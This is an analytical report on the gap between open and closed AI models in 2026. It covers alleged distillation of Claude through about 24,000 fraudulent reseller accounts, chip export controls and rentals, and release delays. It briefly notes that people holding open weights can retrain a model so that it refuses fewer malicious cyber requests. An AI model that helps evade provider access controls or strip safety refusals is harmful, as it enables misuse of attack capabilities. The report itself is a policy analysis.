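In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. It traced the traffic to the three companies through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity.

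In June Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in a letter to two US senators. The letter described 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for Moonshot and MiniMax. The table applies the same range to all four companies:

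| Company | Exchanges alleged | Possible tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

For comparison, Olmo 3's developers used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune it on example answers. Lambert thought the amounts for Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he called DeepSeek's use negligible. That can't be judged from the token count alone, because DeepSeek had transferred much of R1's skill to Qwen with about four billion tokens. However, some of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were for grading answers or rewriting politically sensitive ones, and were probably much shorter than agent tasks.

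Anthropic concluded that these companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its figures are evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers, but they don't show how much the resulting models improved. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports the export controls that the argument defends. However, its count leaves out any accounts it missed and any use of other American models.

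The alleged numbers of exchanges don't match the companies' results very well. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many as DeepSeek, but in May 2026 CAISI rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro the strongest Chinese model it had tested. Differences in budgets and undetected use could explain this, so the comparison is only weak evidence against a large effect from training on closed models' outputs.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

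After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Decoder. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for this, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

China's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) also rejected the claim, citing the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. At least one, Thinking Machines, used data from the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Thinking Machines was itself trying to catch up, so its case doesn't show that the leading labs gain much from Chinese models.

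The timing makes it unlikely that K3 was distilled mainly from Fable. Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to affect K3. The US Commerce Department restricted Fable on June 12, and Freifeld reported that Anthropic then disabled access to it worldwide, about five weeks before K3's launch. thezvi thought much of the distillation was probably from Fable, but an older Claude model fits the dates better.

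K3's statements about itself are some of the best evidence that it was trained on Claude's text. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that when K3 was asked who it was ten times on July 17, it said four times that it was Claude. By July 20 K3 had stopped doing this, perhaps because Moonshot had fixed it on its servers. Greenblatt also got K3 to produce dated version names, such as Claude Opus 4.5's, which Claude models never give for themselves.

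These answers don't show how much of Claude's text K3 trained on, or whether Moonshot collected it deliberately. The web now contains a great deal of text written by Claude, and a small amount may be enough to make a model identify as Claude. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that open models often began to identify as GPT or Claude after being fine-tuned on answers that models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave to 1,000 everyday questions, even though the researchers had removed every example that named a model or lab. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes claims to be DeepSeek when asked in Chinese what model it is.

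K3's style suggests that it has more than one source. In scenarios that tempted models to lie, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a characteristic phrase about being honest "with you" in 88% of its answers, K3 in 11% and GPT-5.2 in none. Greenblatt found that K3 expressed its values much as Claude does, but that its hidden reasoning was more like that of OpenAI's models.

The Decoder suggested that K3's weak cyber scores might be another sign of distillation, because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and K3 would have had no Claude answers to them to learn from. But about a month later, GLM-5.3 came close to Claude Mythos Preview at building attacks, so Z.ai must have found another way to train those skills.

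### Why distillation can't produce a lead

Outside developers can't distil a model until they have access to it. Anthropic reported that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to collect the answers and train on them, while Anthropic could already work on the next model. If a leading developer keeps its best model private, followers have to wait even longer.

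A model trained on another model's outputs can still surpass it. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was once ahead of Claude Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. An open developer might similarly surpass an older model it learned from by adding its own data and reinforcement learning. To pass the current leader, though, its improvements would have to exceed the leader's own, including any the leader hasn't released.

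The benefit of distillation also shrinks as the follower catches up, because a model one month ahead can solve far fewer of the tasks the student fails than a model eight months ahead can. In the lag formula, it therefore raises $s$ most when the lag is long, and can't keep $s$ high enough to bring the lag to zero.

### How much it explains

Few people in this debate deny that distillation helps, and the main disagreement is about what would happen without it. Anthropic's figures cover what the Chinese companies did, and Epoch AI estimates how much compute distillation saves. But *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) concludes that if the companies lost access, they would replace it without much trouble.

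Beren's best evidence is an early version of R1, which DeepSeek trained from a pre-trained model using only reinforcement learning, with no examples of reasoning. This was less efficient, but it worked. Beren argues that the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and grading them reliably, and that distillation solves neither. Companies could also pay human experts to write example answers, as American labs do through firms such as Scale and Mercor. Beren works at Zyphra, which distils because it is much cheaper than hiring experts, so he knows the practice first-hand but also has a reason to defend it.

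According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, cutting off access to American models would probably set Chinese companies back temporarily, with independent labs hurt most and large technology companies hurt less because they have their own data. Chinese companies can also distil each other's models, whose weights are public. The newest American model may not be the best one to distil from, since Lambert reports that the developers of OpenThoughts and Olmo often got better results from smaller, less obvious models.

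Lambert also argues that distillation is becoming less important because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicted that restricting distillation would not decide the balance between open and closed models. That is plausible for coding and mathematics, where open models are already strong, but less convincing for new fields. Lambert himself names CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American labs are far ahead, as a case where a frontier model's answers would help a follower get started.

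Most others who have studied or used K3 take a middle position. thezvi thinks distillation is clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it. Dean Ball, who works for Moonshot's competitor OpenAI, said that distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

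A controlled experiment could settle much of this. A developer would train two copies of the same pre-trained model on the same prompts, one with Claude's answers and the other with answers from human experts or the developer's own earlier models. Both copies would then go through the same reinforcement learning. The developer would test them on private benchmarks and measure how much extra compute the second copy needed to match the first. The comparison would also have to include the cost of the replacement answers, since distillation is attractive largely because it is cheap.

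At the growth rates used earlier, losing access to closed models would lengthen the lag by less than a month if the second copy needed only 20% more compute, and by about six months if it needed four times as much compute.

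## Newer chips and access to them

New AI chips, like better algorithms, make earlier training runs cheaper for followers and larger runs possible for leaders. But new chips are harder to get than published methods, which everyone can read on the same day. A developer needs money, available supply and sometimes a government licence to use a new chip, and the largest buyers tend to get it first.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

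Nvidia's data-centre chips have gone through three generations since 2022. The table uses Nvidia's published specifications. CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin* compares those of the two newer chips. One PFLOP/s is $10^{15}$ operations a second.

| | H100 (Hopper) | B200 (Blackwell) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | 2022 | Late 2024 | Second half of 2026 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.0 PFLOP/s | 5 PFLOP/s | 17.5 PFLOP/s |
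| Memory | 80 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip, each way | 0.45 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| Chips on one fast network | 8 | 72 | 72 |

Rubin is almost nine times as fast as the H100 when both use 8-bit numbers. With more precise 16-bit numbers, it is only about four times as fast, based on NVIDIA's figures for a site with 40,000 Rubin chips. Developers who can't train reliably at low precision therefore get less than half the improvement.

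Memory matters because a mixture-of-experts model needs room for all its parameters, not only the active ones. Holding the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take 20 H100s, nine B200s or six Rubin chips, and users' conversations would need additional memory.

Reading the parameters can also take much longer than the arithmetic. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, or 52 GB if each takes up half a byte. Reading that much from memory takes an H100 about 16 milliseconds and Rubin about 2.4, while Rubin could do the arithmetic in roughly a hundredth of a millisecond. Developers therefore generate many texts at once, so that they can use each read for many tokens. This helps less in a sparse model, because different tokens use different experts. Those experts are on different chips, so the links between chips have to be fast too. The 72 chips in a Blackwell rack can exchange data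 at full speed, but the speed drops to a ninth once data leaves the rack, according to Epoch AI.

Reinforcement learning benefits especially from faster memory and links because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Comparing FLOP alone probably understates what owners of the newest chips have gained.

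### One training run on two generations

Consider a run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on chips that reach 30% of their theoretical speed. On H100s it takes

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{25}}{1.98 \times 10^{15} \times 0.30 \times 3600} \approx 23\ \text{million chip-hours}.$$

The cost estimate assumes that a developer uses each chip constantly for four years and that an installed H100 costs $40,000. An installed Blackwell chip costs about $70,000, based on a large project in Malaysia reported in Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

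| | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 23.4 million | 9.3 million |
| Time on 20,000 chips | 49 days | 19 days |
| Hardware cost per chip-hour | $1.14 | $2.00 |
| Hardware cost of the run | $26.7 million | $18.5 million |

The newer chip, the B200, cuts costs by about 30%, not counting electricity, staff or failed runs. The saving would disappear if the B200s reached only 20% of their theoretical speed, for instance because their software was still immature.

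Rubin would finish the run in five and a half days. Nvidia claims in a datasheet hosted by the vendor PNY that training DeepSeek-R1 takes a quarter as many Rubin chips as B200s, slightly fewer than Rubin's 3.5-fold advantage in arithmetic speed would suggest. A run on Rubin would also cost less than one on the B200 if each installed Rubin chip cost under $245,000.

Energy use also falls. Nvidia's 40,000-chip site draws 100 megawatts, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip, so the run would take about 6.6 gigawatt-hours. H100s, rated at 700 watts each, would use about 16 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and other equipment. Electricity is a small part of the bill, but using less of it per run lets a developer with a fixed power supply do much more training. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Since each Rubin chip does only 3.5 times as much arithmetic,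 the figure probably comes from a workload that also benefits from Rubin's faster memory.

Who gets the newer chips first has a larger effect on the gap. If the closed leader replaces its H100s with the same number of B200s while the open developer keeps its H100s, the leader can do 2.5 times as much training in the same 49 days. At the growth rates used earlier, that would lengthen the lag by about four months, until the open developer upgraded too.

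### What China may buy and what arrived

Most leading open-weight developers are Chinese, so US export controls on chips also affect the gap between open and closed models. The US government bans sales of Blackwell and Rubin chips to China. In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a limit on shipments to half the quantity shipped to American customers.

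By May 2026 the US government had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had delivered none, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. US and Chinese rules conflicted. Washington required buyers to use the chips only inside China, while Beijing told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

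Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and several internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. Most of these can't have been part of the quarter's sales, which would cover that many chips only if they sold for as little as $4,000 each. On November 17 Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China.

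If the figure of 600,000 is right, Beijing was holding back about two thirds as much computing power as Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, will produce in all of 2026. American controls are therefore only part of the reason Chinese developers are short of chips. China's government is also accepting a shortage now to build up its own chip industry.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could still rent the newest chips in other countries. American rules from 2023 barred exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention selling that entity computing time. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand grew to meet this demand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US export controls, now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since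 2023.

A new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre in the world that will give companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out. The unit multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores $1{,}979 \times 8 \approx 15{,}800$, so the threshold is

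$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{H100s},$$

or about 300 B200s. With 760 H100s, the training run in the example would take three and a half years.

Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in sales next year. Nvidia expects no loss of total revenue because it has a backlog of orders for chips like Rubin, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Chips that Chinese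 companies would have rented may therefore go to those companies' competitors.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* shows how much depends on rental. It counted China's chips by source and converted them into the equivalent number of H100s:

| Source | Median estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
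| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

More than a third of this compute is in the category that the new rule restricts. The total is also small for a whole country. China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents are shared by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and everyone else, while OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million at the end of 2025.

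The smuggling estimate is the weakest. News of a single alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The estimate for rented chips is also very uncertain, because cloud companies don't say how much of their capacity Chinese customers use.

### Traces of Blackwell in open models

ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese developers could use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. The delay seems unlikely to matter when all the chips are in one foreign data centre, since the developer can send the training data there in advance. Judging by recent models, Chinese developers also seem to have trained on Blackwell chips somewhere.

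Before training starts, a developer fills the model with random numbers. Their pattern depends on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores, and traces of it survive in the finished weights. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* tried hardware configurations until one reproduced the pattern. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same companies' earlier models matched Hopper. The method also correctly identified the hardware behind all 24 models that Unemployment Labs tested whose developers had disclosed it.

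The traces show which chips created the initial weights. They don't prove that the same chips did the training, and they don't show where those chips were or how the company got access to them.

Unemployment Labs estimated that Kimi K3 and V4 Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months, but had little confidence in these figures. The figures are at least plausible. If K3's pre-training took between $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ and $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, as estimated earlier, it would have needed 1,000 to 2,000 B200s for 75 days at 30% utilisation, or twice as many at 15%. The top of that range, 4,000 B200s, is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, less than 1% of China's estimated total.

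Export controls are therefore unlikely to prevent a single training run of K3's size as long as Chinese companies can smuggle or rent a few thousand chips. They have more effect on developers' other uses of compute, such as experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users.

### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei made about three quarters of the Chinese-designed compute in ChinaTalk's count. Epoch AI compares Huawei's position in 2026 with Nvidia's. The Huawei figures are for the Ascend 950DT, the version of the company's newest chip with faster memory, and the chip's price is an assumption.

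| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| The same in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit speed of a leading chip | 2 PFLOP/s | 13.5 PFLOP/s (B300) |
| Memory bandwidth of that chip | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Price of that chip | about $20,000 | about $40,000 |

Nvidia's chip does about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend chip, but the two have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Ascend chips are therefore more competitive for generating text, where bandwidth is often the limit, than for pre-training. Huawei also connects many more chips into one system, and plans to connect 8,192 this year, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. But its network can't carry traffic between all of them at full speed, so the benefit depends on software that keeps most of the traffic local.

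Huawei's software is a weak point. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers couldn't complete a run. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* looked at the 4,000 most-downloaded open models in May 2026 and found that Z.ai was the only notable developer to disclose training on Ascend.

Chinese chips have been used more for post-training and running models than for pre-training. A team that included Huawei says it post-trained DeepSeek's V4 Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular open models for users. V4 Pro's weights also carry the trace of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which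 is consistent with Chinese developers pre-training on Nvidia chips where they can and using domestic ones for other work.

Huawei has enough chips in one place for a large training run. Its data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It could complete the $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP run in 12 days at 30% utilisation, or 36 days at 10%. But the site cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $28,000 for installed Blackwell chips in Malaysia. The Malaysian figure may not include all the buildings.

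### Wider until 2028, narrower after that?

Epoch AI's April forecast that the gap between Chinese and American models would not narrow much for two or three years was based on export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. Epoch AI was much less certain about later years. Its analysis of Huawei supports the near-term forecast. Much of Huawei's production in 2026 relies on high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled before American controls took effect or has since smuggled in, and the stockpile is running out. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei would produce around a million H100-equivalents in 2028, hardly more than in 2026. Over the same two years, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million to nearly 100 million.

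Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much compute as Huawei, up from 26 times. If the compute used to train each side's best model changed in proportion to chip output, the lag would grow by about six months. Training compute does not have to follow chip output, because a single training run uses so few of the available chips and Chinese companies have other sources of compute. But the new limit on rentals cuts off the largest of those sources, unless the US government grants licences freely or fails to enforce the rule.

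American policy could change this forecast. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Smuggled memory could in principle add even more. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide in 2028, its output that year would rise from about one million H100-equivalents to 11 million. That would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's output, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

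The argument for a narrower gap is that China could make more of its own chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they used all their advanced capacity for them. Memory would then be the main limit, and Chinese companies are expanding memory production quickly. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028, but a much larger share than 1%.

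The software for Ascend chips could also improve, because Chinese developers who have to use the chips will find and report faults. The forum post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. That would require China to master extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to make the most advanced chips, and power shortages to slow American data centres. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

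On this evidence, the gap in chip supply will probably widen until about 2028 and may narrow afterwards. The forecast of widening is better supported because it depends mostly on factories and stockpiles that already exist.

### Open developers outside China

None of these restrictions prevents American or European companies from training open models on the newest chips. The November rule added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The French company Mistral, for example, can buy Rubin chips if it can afford them and Nvidia can supply them.

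Money and supply are still serious obstacles. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave were due to receive the first Rubin systems, according to AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, and smaller developers mostly have to rent from companies like these. But a wealthy American company could close much of the gap between open and closed models without any change in China's position. Meta showed this when it trained Llama 3.1 405B with more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Forecasts about Chinese chips therefore apply to the open-closed gap only as long as Chinese developers make the best open models.

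### Models that run on a gaming card

New chips also change how soon people can run a capable model at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that one high-end gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run open models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The card cost under $2,500, according to a copy of the finding on Longterm Wiki. Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

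The finding covers models with up to about 40 billion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a model of that size takes up 20 GB, which fits in the card's 32 GB of memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 49 of these cards just to hold its weights. Progress on home computers therefore depends on how much capability developers can fit into small models, and releasing a very large open model doesn't immediately help. As of late November 2026, Epoch AI had published no update, so it isn't known whether small models have kept pace with the frontier since the original finding.

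## Decisions to release or withhold models

Compute limits what a developer can train, but the developer decides who may use the model. Publishing the weights, withholding them or delaying a launch can change the measured gap even if the developer's compute stays the same. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that the gap depends a lot on which labs choose to be open, and thought this was probably even harder to predict than compute.

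### Meta's changes of course

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about as much compute as the best closed model of July 2024. In an essay that month, Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models protect privacy, that public scrutiny makes them safer, and that outside developers would help improve Meta's models. Meta later reportedly discussed dropping the open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth in favour of a closed model, and in 2026 it released its next-generation model, Muse Spark, as closed.

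Meta soon returned in part to open releases. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a smaller open-weight model, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. On October 15 it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as a version of the closed model. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active.

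Meta has returned to open releases with Muse Spark Open, but the model doesn't yet seem to have set a new record for open models the way Llama 3.1 did. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a command-line environment, it scored 6%, against 40% for GLM-5.3 and 41% for Mistral Large 4. Mistral chose that comparison to advertise its own model, so Muse Spark Open might compare better on a broader set of tests. Meta had nearly as much computing capacity as Anthropic at the end of 2025, yet Muse Spark Open activates fewer than half as many parameters as Kimi K3.

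One open developer withholding its models would affect the gap less than a well-funded closed developer releasing its own. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K2.5 closed in January 2026, the best open ECI score would probably have been DeepSeek-V3.2's 146.5 instead of 148.2, a difference of about six weeks at the frontier's usual pace of improvement. If one of the leading closed developers openly released its best model, the gap would close immediately.

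### Late weights and second-best models

Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed, a practice that Epoch AI dates to mid-2024. Alibaba can therefore build more capable models than its best open Qwen model. OpenAI has also released open weights while keeping its best models closed, since gpt-oss-20b took only about as much compute to train as GPT-3. Baidu released ERNIE 4.5 as an open model after DeepSeek's success, but Epoch AI wasn't sure whether Baidu had returned to closed models with ERNIE 5.0.

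Other developers publish their best models some time after announcing them. For Mistral Large 4, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the preview date. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the release date of the weights, which is slightly earlier than the date PYMNTS reported.

| Model | Announced or launched | Weights published | Delay |
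|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 16 | July 27 | 11 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 6 | October 29 | 23 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | 12 days |
| GLM-5.4 | November 23 | No date set | Unknown |

Z.ai had also held back the GLM-5.3 weights when it announced the model in August, though anyone could download it by October.

Mistral kept training Large 4 while it waited to publish the weights. It reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tests the published weights but dates the model to October 6 will therefore overestimate what it could do on that date.

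These delays are short compared with a lag of four to eight months, but safety work could make them longer. A company can restrict or withdraw a closed model after finding a problem, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests. These refusals are useful for ordinary users, but someone with the weights can retrain the model to refuse less.

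### Who pays for an open model

By the time a developer decides whether to release a model's weights, it has already paid for the training. Rising training costs, which many people expect to push developers to close their best models, can therefore affect the decision only through the cost of the next model.

Suppose a closed model would earn its developer $800 million after running costs, while an open version would earn $300 million because other companies could host it too. If the next model costs $200 million, either version would fund it. If it costs $600 million, only the closed version would. As costs rise, developers that would prefer to stay open lose that option unless they have other funding.

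Demand for open models is already large, but much of the income goes to companies other than their developers. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Model developers can recover some of this income through licences. Moonshot requires very large operators to make a separate agreement, and Meta's licence has "limited commercial terms" that let many, but not all, outside developers use Muse Spark Open for free.

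Closed developers can also train directly on feedback from customers who use tools such as Claude Code for real work. In his mid-2026 forecasts for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert called this the first clear technical area in which closed developers could dominate. When customers run an open model on their own servers, its developer doesn't see how they use it.

Some companies can make money from open models in other ways. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run AI, and Google can rent out computers to run its open Gemma models. Lambert expects American open models, including Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron, to start regaining usage share in early 2027. Google has less reason to publish its strongest models, though, because it sells access to Gemini. Sales of hardware and cloud services may therefore fund many good open models but none at the frontier.

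National policy is another motive for releasing models. Mistral trained Large 4 in Europe and presents it as a basis for "sovereign AI", meaning systems that governments and companies can run under their own control. Lambert expects more governments to want this as they realise how much they depend on a few companies. He also thinks bans on open models are unworkable. Training a model close to the frontier costs little compared with serving it on a large scale, so if the United States banned such models, another country could train and publish one.

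Lambert, however, separates demand for open models from their supply, which he thinks depends entirely on economics. He expected Chinese open developers to run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later. If the trouble began in December, the first signs would come between March and September 2027, so the strong open releases of autumn 2026 are little evidence either way. Alibaba's subscription-only Qwen4-Max fits his forecast. The delay to GLM-5.4 might too, but Z.ai attributes it to safety work.

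### Models the public can't test

Closed developers usually have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources on debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. The sources did not quantify the gap in months or benchmark points, but the companies have shown some of what these models can do. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem.

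OpenAI has also disclosed how well its models predict text after pre-training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It reported log-perplexity, the same kind of loss that Gundlach and colleagues used, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the company's next internal model.

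That is good evidence of an unreleased lead, but it can't be converted into a time lag. The measure covers only pre-training, and GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same on it despite almost three years of progress between them. The researcher Toby Ord also suspected that the curve's shape was partly an artefact. Mowshowitz doubted this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of data.

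The arithmetic for a known delay is simple:

$$\text{lag between finished models} = \text{measured lag} + \text{closed delay} - \text{open delay}$$

A release delay is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose an open model is released four months after a closed model that it matches. If the closed model was finished three months before its release, the open developer was seven months behind. If the open developer also held its own model for a month before releasing it, the gap falls to six months.

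This changes the efficiency implied by a measured lag. With a compute ratio of 10 and the growth rates used earlier, a four-month lag implied that open developers were about four times as efficient as the leader, whereas a seven-month lag implies they are only about twice as efficient.

### GPT-4 waited seven months

Delays of this kind aren't new. OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. Cloutier and colleagues pointed this out in reply to the suggestion that safety testing at closed labs had made open models' recent results look better than they were. They put the delay between the end of Claude Mythos's training and the public release of Claude Fable at 114 days, assuming that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026.

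If closed developers always waited the same time between training a model and releasing it, lags measured from release dates would all be too short by the same amount, and the trend would not change. Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 16 months after GPT-4's release but 23 months after OpenAI had finished training it. If closed developers' delays shrank from 218 days to 114, the measured lag would have grown by about three and a half months even with no change in the lag between finished models. Two models from different companies can't establish that trend, especially when one date is an assumption. Still, they don't support the idea that longer delays explain why open models seemed to catch up faster.

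The reply is weaker for models that companies withhold or release only to some users. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but restricted access to it. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to matching it at building attacks on software. The lag was therefore about six months if measured from the assumed end of Mythos's training, four months from its announcement, or two months from Fable's release in June. Restricted access also gives trailing developers fewer model outputs to use for distillation.

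OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but planned to give only a small group of testers its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios. A test of the public version can therefore understate the cyber capabilities OpenAI has built, and this is the field where people most want to know how long they have to prepare.

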